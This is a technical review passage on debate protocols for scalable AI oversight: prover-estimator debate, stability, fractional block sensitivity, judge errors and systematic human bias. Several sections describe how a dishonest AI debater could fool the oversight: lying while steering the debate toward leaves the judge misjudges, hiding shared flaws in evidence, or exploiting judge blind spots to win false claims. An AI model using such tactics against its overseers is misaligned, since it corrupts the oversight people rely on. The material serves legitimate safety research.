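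3. The estimator says how likely each combination of answers to the subclaims is. This also gives a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. The protocol draws one combination with those probabilities and applies the aggregation rule. The result is 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it receives (result − p)/ρ^k, where k is the number of splits left, including this one. If it said "too high", it receives the same amount with the opposite sign, and if it said "about right", it receives nothing.
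5. The prover picks one subclaim. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After the last split, the prover says whether the estimate for the chosen leaf is too low or too high, and the judge decides the leaf. The prover receives (answer − p) or its opposite, this time without any division.

The estimator pays whatever the prover receives, so a negative reward is a gain for the estimator. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the rewards have the following scale:

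| Stage | Largest reward |
|---|---|
| First answer | 1/256 |
| First split | 1/64 |
| Second split | 1/16 |
| Third split | 1/4 |
| Judge's decision | 1 |

Each time a claim is split into subclaims, the protocol on average compares the probability the estimator gave the claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. If the two differ, the prover is rewarded only if it predicts which is higher. Only the last comparison involves the judge.

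In the factoring example, an honest estimator says that the chance of N being prime is 0%. When the prover offers its ten ranges, the estimator replies that exactly one of the subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability, and the chance that all ten are true is still 0%, so the estimates are consistent. (An estimator that treated the subclaims as independent would imply a chance of 0.9^10, or 35%, that all ten are true, and the prover could collect the difference.)

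The prover now has to pick a range and bet on it. If it says 90% is too low, it is right by 10 points nine times out of ten and wrong by 90 points the other time, which averages zero. If it keeps splitting the range, the estimator gives each part 99%, then 99.9%, and so on. So a lying prover can't gain, on average, from a flaw it can't locate better than the estimator can.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing code written as one giant function. The reviewer may be sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one. Under these rules, the reviewer can give low probabilities, and the programmer has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test is convincing.

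A dishonest estimator, however, is eventually penalized. Suppose a claim is true but the estimator gives it 30%. This lie reduces its penalty on the first answer by 0.7/256. The prover says "too low". If the estimator now gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, they imply 100%, and it is penalized 0.7/64. To avoid this, it must misstate the subclaims too. If errors in the subclaims can grow at most fourfold on the way to the claim, at least one subclaim must be off by at least 17.5 points. The prover picks that one. After the next split, some subclaim is off by at least 4.4 points, and after the last split, some leaf is off by at least 1.1. The judge says the leaf is true, and the estimator is penalized 0.011, which is again 0.7/64. The penalty is therefore four times what the lie gained, whether the estimator abandons it early or late.

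### Stability

That calculation depends on how fast errors can grow between subclaims and claim. An argument is *stable* with parameter ρ if it meets the following condition: whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most ρδ. The errors may be correlated in any way. (Complexity theorists know an equivalent measure as fractional block sensitivity.)

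For example, suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and two thirds of them do. The majority can be overturned only if at least a quarter of the supporting papers, or one sixth of all papers, are misjudged. If each answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the average share of supporting papers misjudged is at most δ. The probability of misjudging at least a quarter of them is therefore at most 4δ, because otherwise the average would be higher than δ. This gives ρ = 4.

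A larger majority is more stable, and the difference affects the prover's reward. The last column shows what an honest prover can count on after three splits, if every split has a majority of that size and many subclaims:

| Share of subclaims that are true | ρ | Guaranteed payoff, 1/ρ⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1/16 |
| 90% | 2.25 | about 1/26 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 1/256 |
| 55% | 11 | 1/14,641 |
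| 51% | 51 | about 1 in 6.8 million |

Under the "all" rule with q true subclaims, a single error overturns the result, so ρ = q. With ten subclaims per split, the guaranteed payoff is 1/10,000.

The 2025 preprint mistakenly defined stability as a limit on the error in each *conditional* probability, meaning the probability of a subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition instead limits the error in each *marginal* probability, the overall probability of a subclaim.

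For example, suppose there are 99 papers and 66 support the claim, so 17 have to be misjudged to overturn the majority. If every conditional probability is off by at most 5 points, the errors are about as scattered as independent ones. The chance that 17 happen together is then less than one in 10 million, so the argument looks extremely stable. But an estimator can instead assign a 19% chance to some random group of 17 supporting papers being wrong. Each paper's marginal probability is still off by only 5 points, yet the estimate for the claim is off by 19. The honest prover would then find only small errors to dispute in the subclaims.

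The preprint required arguments in which errors halve at each split. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator who assigns each subclaim 90% probability should assign the claim, say, 95%. This works if there is a separate reason to doubt each subclaim, but if the same doubt applies to all of them, the claim can be no more certain than 90%. Under the corrected definition, ρ is therefore at least 1 for any argument that errors could overturn, and the rewards have to grow by a factor of ρ at each stage.

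### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable with parameter ρ, an honest prover receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η can be as small as one likes.

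A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly thus receives at most 60% of the honest payoff, plus η. Developers can also use this bound to check on training. If the estimator is as good as the theorem requires and the prover's payoff is close to 1/ρ^(d+1), the prover must be answering almost all questions correctly.

Only the guarantee for true claims requires stability. If the only honest argument for a true claim is very sensitive to small errors, a dishonest estimator can deny the prover its reward, and training may fail to teach the right answer. But an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest prover earn reward for a false claim.

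The price of soundness is the estimator's computing effort. Up to constant factors, the proof gives an estimator that takes

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

steps, where n is the length of the question and the estimator may consult the prover at each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this comparable to the prover's own effort, because for fixed q it grows only moderately with the length of the question and the number of splits. The constants are another matter. The estimator in the proof lists a probability for every combination of answers, so the factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims, 134 million for nine, and about 10^89 for the 99 papers. η also has to be well below the honest payoff, which with ρ = 4 and three splits is already only 1/256. The theorem therefore covers arguments that split into a few subclaims at a time. A real estimator might do well on wider splits, but nothing in the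 proof ensures it.

The construction behind this figure starts with arbitrary estimates and looks for any pattern that would let the prover distinguish them from the truth, on average over many questions. It shifts the estimates to remove that pattern, then looks for another. Each shift brings the estimates measurably closer to the truth, so the process stops after a limited number of shifts. No one could run it, because finding the patterns requires knowing the true answers. The construction proves that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but an estimator still has to be found by training.

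Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, because the estimator is fitted to one particular prover. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. Small payoffs are likely to make such training slow. For example, when the final leaf is estimated at 90%, the judge's round adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an average payoff of 1/256 reaches twice its standard error only after about 24,000 debates.

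### When the judge is wrong

The theorem allows one debater, the estimator, to be unsure, mistaken or lying about every subclaim, but it assumes that the judge in the last round is an oracle that always gives the correct answer. It's easy to think the theorem also tolerates a fallible judge, because stability is defined in terms of wrong answers and small probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no bound for judge errors, but one follows from the definition of stability. Suppose the judge read the whole tree and got each leaf wrong with probability at most δ. The claims one level up would then be wrong with probability at most ρδ, those above them with probability at most ρ²δ, and the claim at the top with probability at most

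ρ^d · δ.

With ρ = 4, three splits and δ = 0.1%, this is 6.4%. To keep the error at the top below 1%, the judge could be wrong about only one leaf in 6,400.

This bound applies even when errors aren't independent. If one judge in a thousand has a bias that makes them misjudge every leaf, and the protocol draws its judge at random, δ is 0.1% and the bound still applies. But if every judge gets a certain leaf wrong, δ is 100% for that leaf and the bound is useless. We can still count how many such leaves it would take to overturn the result. In a tree where each claim rests on 99 subclaims and 66 of them are true, at least 17³ = 4,913 of the nearly one million leaves would have to be misjudged, compared with just one under the "all" rule.

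The rewards are much more sensitive to judge errors than the tree is, because they depend on the judge's answer to a single leaf. The honest prover is guaranteed 1/256, or about 0.004, while the last round can award a full point. Suppose the judge makes a random error on 1% of leaves and the estimator always states the true answer. A prover can pick any leaf that the estimator puts at 100% and call the estimate too high. It gains a point when the judge errs and loses nothing otherwise, so it earns 0.01 on average. A prover that lies about the claim and does this earns more than twice what honesty guarantees. If it can lead the debate to a leaf that the judge always gets wrong, such as whether 91 is prime, it earns a full point, which is 256 times the honest prover's guarantee.

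The prover would do better still by answering the claim truthfully and then making the same bet, so truthful answers keep their small advantage of 1/256. But training would now reward searching for the judge's mistakes far more than answering correctly. Developers could also no longer infer from a high payoff that the prover was honest.

The estimator could stop losing these bets by learning to predict what the judge will say about a leaf instead of the truth. To stay consistent, it would then have to adjust the estimates above that leaf, so the judge's errors would affect its estimate for the top claim. With random errors, that estimate would be off by at most ρ^d · δ, and the truthful answer would earn more than the false one as long as this bound is below 50%. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 splits, the judge's error rate δ would have to stay below about 0.8%.

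A dishonest estimator can exploit a misjudged leaf by steering the debate toward it. In the example of the 99 papers, suppose the estimator insists that the claim is false although 66 papers support it. At least 17 of these must then fail. The estimator always includes the one paper whose evidence contains the misjudged leaf and picks the other 16 at random, so its estimate is off by 100 points for that paper and by about 25 for each of the other 65. The honest prover in the proof always pursues the largest error, so it follows the paper with the misjudged leaf. If the estimator does this at every split, the debate ends at that leaf, where the judge agrees with the estimator and the lie goes unpenalized. A single misjudged leaf among a million is enough, even though the argument is very stable.

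A prover that knows about the judge's mistake can avoid it by pursuing one of the other papers. This is an advantage over the older protocol, in which the challenger chose the path and an honest proponent had no say in it. The drawback is that a dishonest prover can also choose the path.

Charlie Steiner asked about systematic bias in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose people always rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding claims as improbable. The estimator might defend itself by predicting the human answers. But the prover writes the subclaims after hearing the estimate for the claim, and biased answers can be inconsistent with each other. The prover can choose subclaims that lead the judge to the opposite conclusion, then show that the estimator contradicts either the judge or itself.

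Irving replied that debate is a fast way to evaluate a computation that would otherwise take an enormous number of human answers. If people's biases would spoil the result of the full computation, getting that result faster doesn't fix it. Some protocols may withstand some kinds of systematic error, but Irving called such error a big issue and wanted more work on it.

Judge errors can also cause disproportionately many mistakes while debaters are learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. It shows that for any number m above one, there are problems where the debaters can learn with at most m mistakes if every verdict is sound, but k corrupted verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k · m. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the right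 answer after each attempt, k corrupted answers add only about k mistakes in the long run.

One of their examples shows how this happens. The correct answer is either always yes or always no. Each question has four possible debates, and a sound verdict points to the correct answer in three of them. The debaters can work out the answer after a few rounds, and on average make fewer than nine mistakes however long they continue. If one verdict in three is corrupted so that it always points the wrong way, the share of verdicts that point the right way falls to ¾ · ⅔ = ½, and the verdicts contain no information about the answer. The debaters then have to guess, and on average make three mistakes for every two corrupted verdicts.

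Lechner and colleagues let their debaters cooperate and don't study prover-estimator debate, so these numbers don't apply to it. But the same cause is present there. Debaters never see the true answer to the claim, only a verdict on one small part of the argument, so they have little information to help them correct a misleading verdict.

### How much of the problem it solves

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics. But in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate, and that the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* was a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau asked whether this was because Barnes already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes said it was, because one can always be safe by ignoring every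 argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are equally long and delicate.

The factoring example supports this objection. Its false argument has one flawed range in ten, while an honest argument under the "all" rule might have ten true subclaims at each split. A dishonest estimator can respond to both in the same way, claiming that one unknown subclaim is wrong and giving each a probability of 90%. After six splits of the honest argument, its estimate for a leaf is off by one in a million, and the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is one in 10 million. In practice, a payoff that small would be indistinguishable from zero in training. The protocol therefore stops the false argument from being rewarded, but gives the honest one almost no reward either.

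Barnes also pointed out that the preprint's definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition allows these arguments, with ρ equal to the number of steps, but the payoffs are so small that this changes little in practice.

How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters can find a stable argument. Barnes thought that the honest side in the 2019 physics debates might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Another hope is to design a protocol that, unlike prover-estimator debate, takes into account whether debaters would easily notice a flaw if there were one. For example, mathematicians who understand a proof can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody can tell quickly which range contains a factor of N.

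Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and wanted more experiments with people, along with datasets that test for obfuscation. Pfau suggested asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that the textbook doesn't use, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence that one proof is more natural than another.

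The protocol also needs debaters of similar ability. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that in the theory, both debaters have the same set of heuristics, which in training means using the same model or similar ones. A much stronger prover could find errors in the estimates that the estimator could not avoid, and would be rewarded for them even while defending a false claim.

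### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 preprint proposed a general way to produce stable arguments. For each question to the judge, the prover would supply many pieces of independent evidence, and the protocol would follow the majority. The technique goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The preprint warned that the judge can't confirm that the evidence is independent just by checking it, so somebody has to establish independence another way.

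*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a note by an independent student, examines what happens when the evidence isn't independent. Adding more pieces doesn't help if they all rely on one hidden assumption, just as adding judges doesn't help if they all fall for the same argument. If the assumption is wrong with probability δ, the majority is also wrong with probability δ. Spot checks miss the problem because each piece on its own is wrong no more often than in the honest case. The prover chooses what the evidence has in common, so the judge doesn't know where to look.

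The note calls this the worst case, but an adversary could do better. A hidden flaw that spoils only just over half of the evidence can occur almost twice as often without raising the error rate of any single piece, so the majority is wrong with probability close to 2δ.

As a partial defence, the note suggests measuring how strongly a prover's errors were correlated in past debates, and not trusting majorities when the correlation is too high. This requires a long record of debates with known answers, and an adversary could behave well until it had built that record.

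The corrected version of prover-estimator debate no longer contains the majority construction, so this objection doesn't affect its theorem. The new definition of stability allows for the worst possible correlation. For a majority taken over unanimous evidence, ρ = 2, which matches the doubling of the error that a flaw in half of the evidence would cause.

The corrected theorem covers the case where a stable argument exists, but it no longer includes a general method for constructing one. The judge's side also still has to consider shared causes when it accepts an aggregation rule. If 60 of 99 papers use the same faulty dataset, each may look convincing, but "most papers support the claim" is then a bad reason to believe it.

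## Fractional block sensitivity debate: rejecting arguments that hang on too little

Prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest prover its reward only if its argument is stable, but the protocol doesn't check for stability. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that does. A proponent whose conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims loses immediately. If the argument passes, the challenger draws subclaims at random with carefully chosen weights, which finds a lie reasonably often even if the challenger doesn't know where it is.

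### The rules

Both sides agree beforehand on the aggregation rule, the number of splits d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. The proponent says whether the claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The proponent splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true. Under the aggregation rule, these answers must lead to the proponent's answer to the current claim, or the proponent loses.
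2. The challenger computes how sensitive the result is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the proponent loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger draws one subclaim, using weights from the same computation, and the proponent has to defend its answer to that subclaim in the next round.

After d rounds the judge decides the leaf, and the proponent wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

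In the factoring example, the dishonest proponent argues that N is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. If any one of these answers were wrong, the conclusion would be too, so the sensitivity is 10. With ρ = 4, the proponent loses in the first round, and nobody has to find the factor.

### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose a study of caffeine counts as sound if its students were assigned at random (R) and at least two of three reanalyses (A, B and C) reproduce its result. The proponent says all four subclaims are true. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the verdict that the study is sound. Here the smallest sensitive blocks are {R}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}.

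To compute the *fractional block sensitivity* (fbs), give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. The blocks that contain any one subclaim may weigh at most 1 in total. Within that limit, make the total weight as large as possible:

fbs = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks containing i, for every subclaim i.

In the example, {R} can have weight 1 and each of the three pairs ½, for a total of 2.5.

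This is a linear program, and every linear program has a *dual*, a mirror-image problem with the same optimum. The dual puts weights t_i on the subclaims instead. Every sensitive block must weigh at least 1, and the total should be as small as possible:

fbs = min Σ t_i, where Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B, for every sensitive block B.

R then needs weight 1 and the reanalyses ½ each, which again makes 2.5.

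The challenger picks subclaim i with probability t_i/fbs, where t_i is the subclaim's dual weight, so it picks R 40% of the time and each reanalysis 20% of the time. If the study isn't sound, either R is false or at least two reanalyses failed. In both cases the challenger picks a false answer at least 40% of the time, which is 1/2.5. If it picked uniformly, it would find a false R only 25% of the time.

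The word "fractional" refers to the overlapping pairs. Ordinary block sensitivity counts only blocks that don't overlap, and the example has at most two of these, such as {R} and {A, B}. *All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent for Total Functions* (2017), which calls the dual weights a fractional certificate, proves that the fractional value is at most √(n · b), where n is the number of subclaims and b is the ordinary block sensitivity. In the example, this bound is √(4 · 2), or about 2.8.

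Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that fractional block sensitivity (fbs) equals the stability parameter of prover-estimator debate. The two are equal because multiplying every weight w_B by δ turns the weights into probabilities of errors, where each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ.

A challenger can prove its objection to an argument by listing sensitive blocks with weights that add up to more than ρ, and it never needs more than q blocks. Finding the best weights can be hard, because q subclaims have up to 2^q blocks, about a million when q is 20. Rules that treat all subclaims alike, such as "most", don't require this search because the weights follow from symmetry.

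### "Most" and "all"

In the 99-paper example, the proponent says that 66 papers support the claim, and overturning the majority requires flipping at least 17 of those. The best dual weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 and zero for the rest, so fbs is 66/17, or about 3.9. With a two-thirds majority, fbs approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

The challenger therefore picks one of the 66 papers at random. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the answers are false, so a draw finds a false answer about a quarter of the time. With a single split, eleven draws are enough to find one with 95% probability. The challenger ignores the 33 papers that the proponent says don't support the claim, since lying about those could only weaken the proponent's case.

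If the proponent says that just 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself. Then fbs is 50, and with ρ = 4 the proponent loses.

Under the "all" rule with n true subclaims, each subclaim is a block by itself, so the fractional block sensitivity is n. The challenger can only pick a subclaim uniformly at random, which gives it a 1/n chance of finding a single lie.

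The sensitivity depends on the answers as well as on the rule. If a proponent argues that "all" fails because one particular subclaim is false, the argument has fbs = 1, since only reversing that answer would change the result. For a program with 1,000 functions, the argument that function 417 has a bug has sensitivity 1, while the argument that every function is bug-free has sensitivity 1,000.

### Why a false claim loses

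Suppose the proponent's answer to the current claim is false, but its split passes both checks. At least one of its answers to the subclaims must be false, because true answers would have led to the true result. Correcting all the false answers would reverse the result, so they form a sensitive block. The dual weights of this block sum to at least 1, and all the weights sum to at most ρ. The draw therefore has probability at least 1/ρ of picking a false answer, which the proponent must then defend in the next round.

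This holds in every round, whatever happened before. After d rounds, the judge sees a false answer to a leaf with probability at least

ρ^(−d).

A proponent that fails a check loses sooner, so its overall chance of losing is at least as high. If the judge is always right, an honest proponent of a true claim always wins, provided it can answer all the subclaims and has an argument with sensitivity of at most ρ at each split.

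With ρ = 4 and three splits, ρ^(−d) is 1/64. A liar may thus win 63 debates out of 64, and the protocol has to repeat the debate. The chance of at least one loss in n runs is

1 − (63/64)^n,

which reaches 95% at about 190 runs. This is far less work than reading the whole tree, which has 970,299 leaves if each claim rests on 99 papers. The proponent has to answer 297 subclaims per run, or about 56,000 in total.

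The challenger doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true, so a small program with a random number generator could serve as the challenger. In the original version of debate, Li and colleagues note, the challenger had to find the flaw. A challenger that knows where the lie is can do better by going straight to it, and their guarantee for honest proponents holds whichever subclaims the challenger picks.

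### How few questions are enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask the human. Their proof combines the judge's side and an honest challenger into one checker. The checker can read the whole tree, exchange any number of messages with the proponent, and choose each question to the human based on earlier answers, but it can ask the human at most m questions.

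Suppose the judge's answers make the claim true and every split in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ. Then the top claim's sensitivity to the leaves is at least ρ^d. If we choose a sensitive block of leaves at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights w_B, any given leaf belongs to the chosen block with probability at most ρ^(−d). On average, the block therefore contains at most m · ρ^(−d) of the checker's questions, so some sensitive block contains at most that many.

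Imagine another judge who gives the opposite answer on that block and agrees everywhere else. For this judge the claim is false, but the checker can notice the difference only if it asks about a leaf in the block. Its chance of accepting the claim therefore differs by at most m · ρ^(−d) between the two judges. To be right with probability 1 − η in both cases, it needs

m ≥ (1 − 2η) · ρ^d.

For ρ = 4, d = 3 and η = 5%, this is 58 questions. The protocol needs about 190, so another protocol could reduce the number by at most a factor of about three. The proof assumes that every leaf has a different question. Chen and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for verification with a single AI system, where the verifier has to check every answer if the output depends on all of them being right.

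These figures are consistent with *Debate is efficient with your time*, which proves that a judge has to read only about 23 bits to settle a debate about a circuit with a million logic gates. The challenger in that paper is all-powerful and can point to the faulty gate. In the lower bound, the challenger has to ask the human about leaves too, and those questions count.

Real debaters fall somewhere in between. A language model has learned a lot about human judgment from its training data and may recognise a flawed paper without asking anyone. The lower bound doesn't rule out a protocol that uses such knowledge, and Li and colleagues leave open whether one exists. A protocol could also get around the bound by using the inner workings of human judgment, as some classical proof systems do with computer programs. Li and colleagues consider this implausible because it would require reading the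 "code" behind a person's answers.

### Guarantees for each question

The soundness guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. If a prover lies on only one question in 1,000, where the lie is most useful to it, the theorem's upper limit on its average payoff falls by only 0.1% of an honest prover's guaranteed payoff, which would hardly affect training. In the new protocol, running the debate 190 times on that question will catch the lie with 95% probability, however honest the proponent is on other questions.

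The guarantees also differ in what they assume about the opponent. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's strategy has to fit one particular prover. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In the new protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, so it works whatever the opponent does. The challenger also has much less to compute. For the 99 papers, it only has to pick one of 66 at random, and doesn't need a probability for every combination of answers.

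Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable and tractable when honesty is dominant. But debaters can't necessarily find a winning strategy just because one exists. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which debaters who don't know how the judge decides never learn the right answers by opposing each other, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. An honest challenger in the new protocol has little to learn, but the proponent still has to learn which answers are true. It learns little from a single debate, since a liar may win 98.4% of the time and an honest proponent wins 100%.

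### When the judge makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the judge is right about the leaf. Suppose instead that the judge makes a random error 1% of the time, with ρ = 4 and three splits as before. An honest proponent wins each run with probability 99%, but wins all 190 runs with probability

0.99^190 ≈ 15%.

If a single lost run is enough to reject a claim, the protocol rejects true claims 85% of the time.

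Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse the same conflict for a person who questions a single AI system and rejects its claim after one failed check. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. In one of their examples, a correctly executed check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the person executes about 98% of checks correctly. With 2 to 11 checks, the person then accepts at most 10% of false claims and rejects at most 20% of true ones.

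In this debate, each run may catch a false claim only 1.6% of the time. At that rate, catching 95% of false claims takes about 190 runs. But if the judge errs at random on 1% of answers, even six runs would reject more than 5% of true claims, so no number of runs can both catch 95% of false claims and reject at most 5% of true ones. Doing both requires a judge that errs at most about once in 3,700 answers.

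The protocol could count losses instead. An honest proponent loses 1% of runs. A lying one loses at least

(1/64) · 0.99 + (63/64) · 0.01 ≈ 2.5%.

It takes about 760 runs to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error each way, by rejecting the claim after 13 or more losses. The cost rises steeply with depth (the last column uses the normal approximation):

| Splits | Runs needed with a perfect judge | True claims rejected if one loss decides | Runs needed when counting losses |
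|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 38% | about 90 |
| 3 | 191 | 85% | about 760 |
| 4 | 766 | over 99.9% | about 8,600 |

A stricter limit on sensitivity reduces the number of runs needed. If ρ is 2.25, which allows majorities of 90% or more, three splits take 33 runs with a perfect judge and about 57 if we count losses.

If errors really are independent, rechecking each lost leaf, as with false alarms in random checks, takes even fewer votes. When the majority of three more votes decides each lost leaf, 193 runs catch a false claim 95% of the time, and the protocol rejects fewer than one true claim in 1,000. An honest proponent loses about two of the 193 runs, so rechecking adds only about six votes.

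Neither method works against errors that the proponent can predict, because a liar can put false answers where the judge will miss them. If 1% of the draws land on leaves that the judge always gets wrong, an honest proponent could lose 1% of runs, while a liar who would otherwise lose 1.6% might lose only about 0.6%. If 1.6% of the draws land on such leaves, the liar might never lose.

A liar needs more blind spots in the judge for some kinds of argument than for others. In a tree where each claim rests on 99 papers, a false claim needs thousands of false leaves, but ρ = 4 also allows splits into four subclaims under the "all" rule, where one false leaf is enough to make the claim false. The prime-counting argument also meets the ρ = 4 limit, because each split has only two parts, which gives it a sensitivity of 2. A judge who believes that 91 is prime will therefore still accept a total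 of 26 primes up to 100, however often the debate runs.

The judge's blind spots are also a good reason to have the protocol, rather than the challenger, choose the subclaims. A dishonest challenger who can choose freely will lead every run to a leaf that the judge gets wrong. If the protocol draws the subclaims at random, each run ends at one of the 66³ = 287,496 leaves in the tree of papers, and the probability that any of 190 runs reaches that leaf is only 0.07%.

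However, an honest challenger who knows where the lie is can no longer point to it. As a compromise in their own protocol, Zhang and colleagues suggest making a fixed share of the checks random and letting the rest follow the dialogue. If half of the runs in this debate were random, about 380 runs would preserve the guarantee against false claims. But a dishonest challenger could still steer the other half towards the judge's mistakes.

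The judge's side also has to confirm that each split is valid, meaning that the answers to the subclaims settle the claim. If it wrongly accepts the first split, the proponent can give true answers from then on and win every run. Repeating the debate can't correct this, since the proponent can use the same split each time.

### Arguments that the limit excludes

Mathematical proofs usually need every step to be right, but the limit on sensitivity doesn't completely rule them out. With ρ = 4, a proof of 64 steps can pass if the proponent splits it four ways, three times in a row. But then ρ^d equals the number of steps, and the judge would do less work by reading all 64 than by deciding 190 leaves. A proof with a million steps would need ten such splits and about three million runs.

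The limit also excludes close cases. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, the claim is true, but a proponent who reports this count loses immediately. It would do better to exaggerate the count to 66, which passes the check, because the draw finds one of the 16 false answers only 24% of the time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy only when an honest argument stays within the limit. A proponent who loses because of the limit made too delicate an argument, but its claim may still be true.

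Li and colleagues defend the limit as natural for claims that rest on fuzzy human judgments. This seems right for the 50 papers. If the judge makes a random error on 1% of papers, the chance of judging all 50 correctly is only 61%, so a majority of one is weak evidence anyway. The defence is less convincing for a proof, where each step can be practically certain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical subclaims as computer-checked Lean proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two classes.

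This could make a long proof much less sensitive. A proof of 10,000 steps would become two subclaims: that Lean accepts the proof, and that the statement in Lean means the same as the original claim. Under the "all" rule, the sensitivity falls from 10,000 to 2. However, the judge still has to decide whether the two statements match, and Zhang and colleagues point out that they may not. A dishonest proponent could look for a translation with a subtle difference that the judge will always miss.

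Some long arguments outside mathematics also need every part to be right. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, two debaters disagree about whether a piece of code works, and the answer depends on which version of a library the company is running. A proof checker can't determine that. The claim that a large program is safe to use may depend on hundreds of such facts, any of which could make it false, so it is too sensitive for this kind of debate and only partly suited to formal proof.

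## Requiring arguments to survive a share of wrong answers

Li and colleagues limit how far a conclusion may depend on a few subclaims, but their protocol still accepts whatever the judge says about a leaf. Two designs from 2025 and 2026 instead assume that some answers are wrong, up to a share ε of the questions, and that nobody knows which. An argument then counts only if its conclusion would stay the same whichever answers were wrong.

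### Why debate needs good human input

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could cause harm by producing false results. Developers would train the agent through debate. The three main assumptions are that training leaves no high-reward strategies unexplored, that debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments, and that the judge is reliable enough on the questions that debates produce. Buhl and colleagues call the last assumption "good human input".

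Nobody can check a superhuman system's answers directly, so these protocols use debate as a shortcut to the verdict that judging every leaf of the full argument tree would give. Mistakes at the leaves can make that verdict wrong, so the protocols need arguments that survive a share of wrong answers from the judge.

Random errors should average out over training, so Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic ones. In their sketch, an AI model imitates the human judges, so systematic errors can come from both the humans and the model's imitation of them. If people are systematically wrong about 2% of leaves and the model departs from them on another 3%, up to 5% of the verdicts are wrong.

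Trial debates could provide some evidence about the human part. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Where no answers are known, researchers can look for known biases but not for undiscovered ones. It is also unclear how low the error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. One of their suggestions is to let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

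### Letting the challenger overwrite the judge

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, turned that suggestion into a rule. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, adds two steps to a debate:

1. The challenger chooses a set of questions, which may contain at most a share ε of all questions.
2. If the debate reaches a question in this set, the challenger supplies the answer. The judge answers all other questions as usual.

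If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every set of changes the challenger could make.

The rule helps an honest challenger correct the judge. Suppose only 46 of 99 papers support a claim about what most papers show, but the judge wrongly thinks four more do. The judge would count 50 and accept the claim. If ε is 5% of these 99 papers, the challenger may overwrite four of the judge's answers. Restoring the true answers lowers the count to 46, so the judge rejects the claim.

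A dishonest challenger can use the same power against true claims, so the proponent needs some margin. If 66 papers support the claim, the challenger can overwrite four of them. The proponent concedes those four and points to the other 62, still a majority. If the judge is also wrong about four of those, 58 remain. A true claim is therefore safe if its argument survives a share 2ε of wrong answers, half from the judge and half from the challenger.

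A chain of 99 steps that must all be right has no margin for wrong answers. The challenger wins by overwriting one step, even if the judge would have been right about all 99.

| Argument | Leaves | Changed answers that can defeat it | Share of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority, one split | 99 | 17 | 17% |
| Two-thirds majority, three splits | 970,299 | 4,913 | 0.5% |
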